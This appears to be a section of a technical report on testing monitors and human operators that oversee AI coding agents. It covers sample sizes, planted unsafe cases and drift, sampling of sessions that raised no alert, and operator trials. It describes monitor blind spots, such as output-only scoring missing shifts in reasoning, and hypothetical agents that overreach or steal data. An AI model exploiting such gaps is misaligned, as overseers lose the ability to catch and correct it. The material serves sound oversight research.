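For a rate of 0.1%, this gives the 3,000 safe cases mentioned earlier. One false alarm among them would raise the 95% upper limit on the rate from 0.1% to 0.16%.

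This test often fails good monitors. A monitor with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an alarm. With 20,000 cases, the team could allow up to 12 alarms and still support the 0.1% limit, and the same monitor would pass 79% of the time.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 sessions come from 100 developers, with 30 sessions each, and false alarms in one developer's sessions have a correlation of 0.1. Dividing 3,000 by 1 + (29 × 0.1), or 3.9, gives an effective sample size of about 770 independent sessions, which raises the upper limit to 0.39%.

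Miss rates are harder to estimate because unsafe cases are scarce. Anthropic's test of auto mode included 52 overreaching actions, which gave a 95% interval for the miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would require about 220 such actions, and to within two points about 1,400.

### Planted unsafe cases

Real cases of the rarest failures accumulate too slowly to test a monitor. Suppose an agent steals customer data once in a million sessions. A company with 10,000 sessions a day would have one theft every 100 days on average. To be 95% confident that its monitor misses fewer than 5% of thefts, the company would need 59 thefts in a row without a miss, which would take about 16 years. It would also have to know about every theft, including any the monitor missed.

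The alternative is to plant cases, as Anthropic did in its study of permission prompts. A team can stage 59 thefts in a test environment within days, using fake customer records. Planted cases can also test every step from the first score to the message on someone's screen. But the people who write them may make them too easy.

Airports have long dealt with this problem. In *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the security screener reports a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the planted images.

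*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images of prohibited items shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The machines added an image to 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners caught 79% of these items. They caught a higher share of the planted images, with the average rising to about 90% over the four years.

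One reason may be that some planted images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners rated 34% of a sample as unrealistic. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The share rated unrealistic was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags.

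The same research group later measured the effect of the visual faults in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), in which 83 screeners searched images from the earlier sample. Threats that lined up badly with the objects around them were easier to find, but removing this fault would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Bad alignment therefore probably explains little of the gap between planted images and covert tests. The difficulty of the covert tests also matters, since in Buser and colleagues' data the odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest.

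Planted images are still useful for comparisons. Buser and colleagues found that screeners who caught more of them also did better in covert tests. A company could likewise use planted commands to compare two bands, or this year with last year, without assuming that real attacks would be caught at the same rate. The commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, so the testers and the classifier might both catch a smaller share of subtle ones.

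Comparing individuals takes many planted cases. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. A reliability of 0.9 would have taken 357 images in the first half-year. In the last half-year it would have taken 728, more than any screener saw, because most scores were so high that they hardly differed. Scores may have risen because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. A developer who answers 50 permission prompts a day, 2.9% of them planted, would need about 14 working weeks to see 100 planted prompts.

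### What planted cases do to attention

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an artificial screening task quadrupled when the share of bags with a threat was cut from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, and decide sooner that there is nothing to find. Planted cases make targets seem more common, so they change the behaviour they are meant to measure.

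In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help students find rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, the students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 planted targets, with feedback after each, improved detection of the ordinary targets. But when every planted target was a T, the students became no better at finding an O.

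An eye-tracking experiment suggested why. Planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, but the students didn't inspect more items; they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. So if a company plants only dangerous deletions, it may teach its developers to notice deletions and may learn nothing about how well they catch uploads.

The evidence conflicts on whether planted cases also raise false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms. In breast screening, planted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people check each image.

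Planting cases can also change how much operators trust alerts. In the 10,000-session example, planting cases at the airport's rate would add about 290 a day, and the middle band would flag 261 of them. Operators would receive 370 alerts a day instead of 109, and 73% would involve a real or planted problem, compared with 8% without planting. They would probably take each alert more seriously. Planting ten cases a day would raise the share only to 15%.

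Buser and colleagues warn that feedback can mislead screeners, who may take "no planted image" to mean that the bag is safe. They recommend keeping covert tests, which give no such signal.

### Planted drift

A team can measure how soon a monitor detects drift by adding a change of known size and speed to recorded data. For example, it can raise every score by 0.02 standard deviations a day from a chosen date, replay the record and note when the monitor alerts. Repeating this from many starting dates, and with several sizes of change, gives the detection delay for each size. The team should also replay the unaltered record, because a monitor that alerts constantly will seem to detect drift quickly.

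With a fixed band of three standard deviations, a shift of one standard deviation takes 44 days to detect on average, with a standard deviation also of about 44 days. Measuring the average delay to within 10% would take nearly 400 separate runs, or more than 46 years on one live system, so most testing has to use recorded or simulated data. Overlapping stretches of the same record resemble each other, so 400 starting dates in one year's data give much less information than 400 independent runs.

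Adding a constant to the scores tests only the chart. To test whether the scores respond to worse behaviour, the team can replace a growing share of ordinary sessions with sessions from a deliberately weakened agent. But Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that an agent's reasoning can shift while its outputs stay stable, and a monitor that scores only outputs would miss this however narrow its band.

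### Reviewing cases below the threshold

Planted cases can't show how many real unsafe sessions raise no alert, so the team also needs to review a random sample of the sessions that raised none. The same formula used for false alarms gives the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe session.

| Share of silent sessions that are unsafe | Reviews needed | Time at ten minutes each |
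|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

The last row is close to the middle band's rate of one miss a day among 9,891 silent sessions. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every unsafe session they read, and would double if reviewers recognised only half.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold reduces the number of reviews needed to find a miss. The narrow band flags 400 sessions a day that the middle band lets through, and on average 0.7 of those 400 are unsafe. A team that samples only from this group needs about 1,700 reviews for a 95% chance of finding a miss, compared with nearly 30,000 if it samples from all silent sessions.

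But the remaining 0.3 misses a day have low scores and may include kinds of attack that the monitor doesn't recognise, so some reviews should go to low-scoring sessions. To estimate the total number of misses, the team has to weight each one it finds by the inverse of the sampling rate. If it reviews one in ten borderline sessions and one in 100 low-scoring ones, a borderline miss counts as ten and a low-scoring miss as 100. Because a single low-scoring miss can change the estimate a lot, the team should also publish the estimate's uncertainty interval.

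### A trial with operators

Suppose a company wants to compare two band widths for developers who supervise coding agents. It randomly assigns developers to a band, gives them similar programming tasks and measures their results, for example by counting the features that pass a hidden set of tests. To show how much developers get done without interruptions, a third group works without alerts in an environment where mistakes do no damage.

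A realistic base rate is the most demanding requirement. If dangerous commands are rare, each developer should see only one or two, so the trial needs many people. In the earlier calculation, asking about only the riskiest half of commands raised the share of dangerous commands that developers stopped from about 11% to at most 17%. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 520 developers for each band if each saw one dangerous command. Showing each developer ten dangerous commands would reduce the number of developers needed, but they would start to expect danger.

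Other work needs a large sample too. If output typically varies by 30% between developers, detecting a 5% loss would take about 560 people for each band. Measuring everyone's output before the trial could reduce this to about 200, if that output correlates at 0.8 with output during it.

The trial has to last long enough for people to get used to the alerts. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more prompts, so a shorter session would have missed much of the problem. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, airport screeners' performance didn't drop over a simulated hour, with or without breaks, although those without breaks reported more distress. Time alone may therefore be a poor guide, and a company could set the trial's length by the number of alerts instead. Reaching 50 may take a morning with permission prompts, but would take five working weeks with a monitor that sends two alerts a day.

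The trial should include both sudden and gradual failures. Some developers encounter one dangerous command at a random point. Others work with an agent that gradually becomes less reliable, and a comparison group works with an agent that doesn't change. The comparison group makes it possible to separate real detection from a tendency to report failures whether or not they occur. Tan and colleagues used data from an experiment with a similar no-change condition.

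Measuring response time from the alert can mislead, because operators may notice a problem before the alert. Wang and Zhou found that 65.6% of real driver takeovers involving braking or steering began before the driver-assistance system disengaged. The danger may also continue after the operator acts. In 78.5% of the takeovers where the car was closing on the one ahead at disengagement, it came closer to a collision in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. A trial should record when the problem began, when the operator first acted and when the danger ended.

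### Measures to publish together

Each common measure can look good while another gets worse, so a company should publish them together for the same band and period.

| Measure | How to report it | How it can mislead alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | For each kind of unsafe case, with the number tested | A very narrow band can catch nearly everything |
| False alarms per hour | For each operator, including the busiest hour | A monitor that never alerts has none |
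| Alert precision | At the real base rate, without planted cases | It rises when unsafe cases become more common |
| Detection delay by drift size | For several sizes, with the average run length when nothing changes | Quick detection of large jumps can hide slow detection of small shifts |
| Response time | From the start of the problem, with the share of alerts nobody answered | Operators may be approving without reading |
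| Concurrent-task performance | Compared with the same work without alerts | Operators may protect it by ignoring alerts |
| Backlog | Number of alerts waiting and the longest wait | Reviewers may be keeping it short by rushing |

Some studies also combine the detection rate H and the false-alarm rate F into one measure of sensitivity. The usual choice, d′, assumes that safe and unsafe scores are equally spread. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, report that studies that varied how often threats appeared favour another measure,

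d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)],

with s at about 0.6. The choice can change the result of a trial. Suppose screeners catch 61% of threats with 2% false alarms when threats are rare, and 84% with 20% false alarms when threats are common. Their d′ falls from 2.3 to 1.8, as though they had become worse at the task, but d_a is about 1.8 both times. They have only become readier to report a threat.

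### When to test again

A test result applies only to the agent, monitor and group of operators that were tested. If one of these changes, the company has to repeat the tests affected by that change.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the model behind the agent | Silent running, planted cases and the baseline for drift |
| New model or instructions in the monitor | Replay, planted cases and planted drift |
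| New tools, permissions or kinds of task | Planted cases that use them, and fresh safe cases |
| New threshold, deadband or persistence rule | Replay, with a check on the number of alerts |
| New users or reviewers, or much more concurrent work | Operator trial |
| An incident the monitor missed | Planted cases based on the incident, and review below the threshold |

After a model update, replaying old sessions is a poor test of the agent, because those sessions show how the previous model behaved. If another firm supplies the model, the company may not know it has been updated. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's design, software regularly checks which version the supplier is running. If the version is new, the agent can lose its validated status, and it isn't allowed to run without it.

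A change of users is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. If a company gives its coding agent to financial analysts who don't write software, the monitor may send the same alerts as before, but the analysts may not be able to tell a harmless command from a dangerous one.
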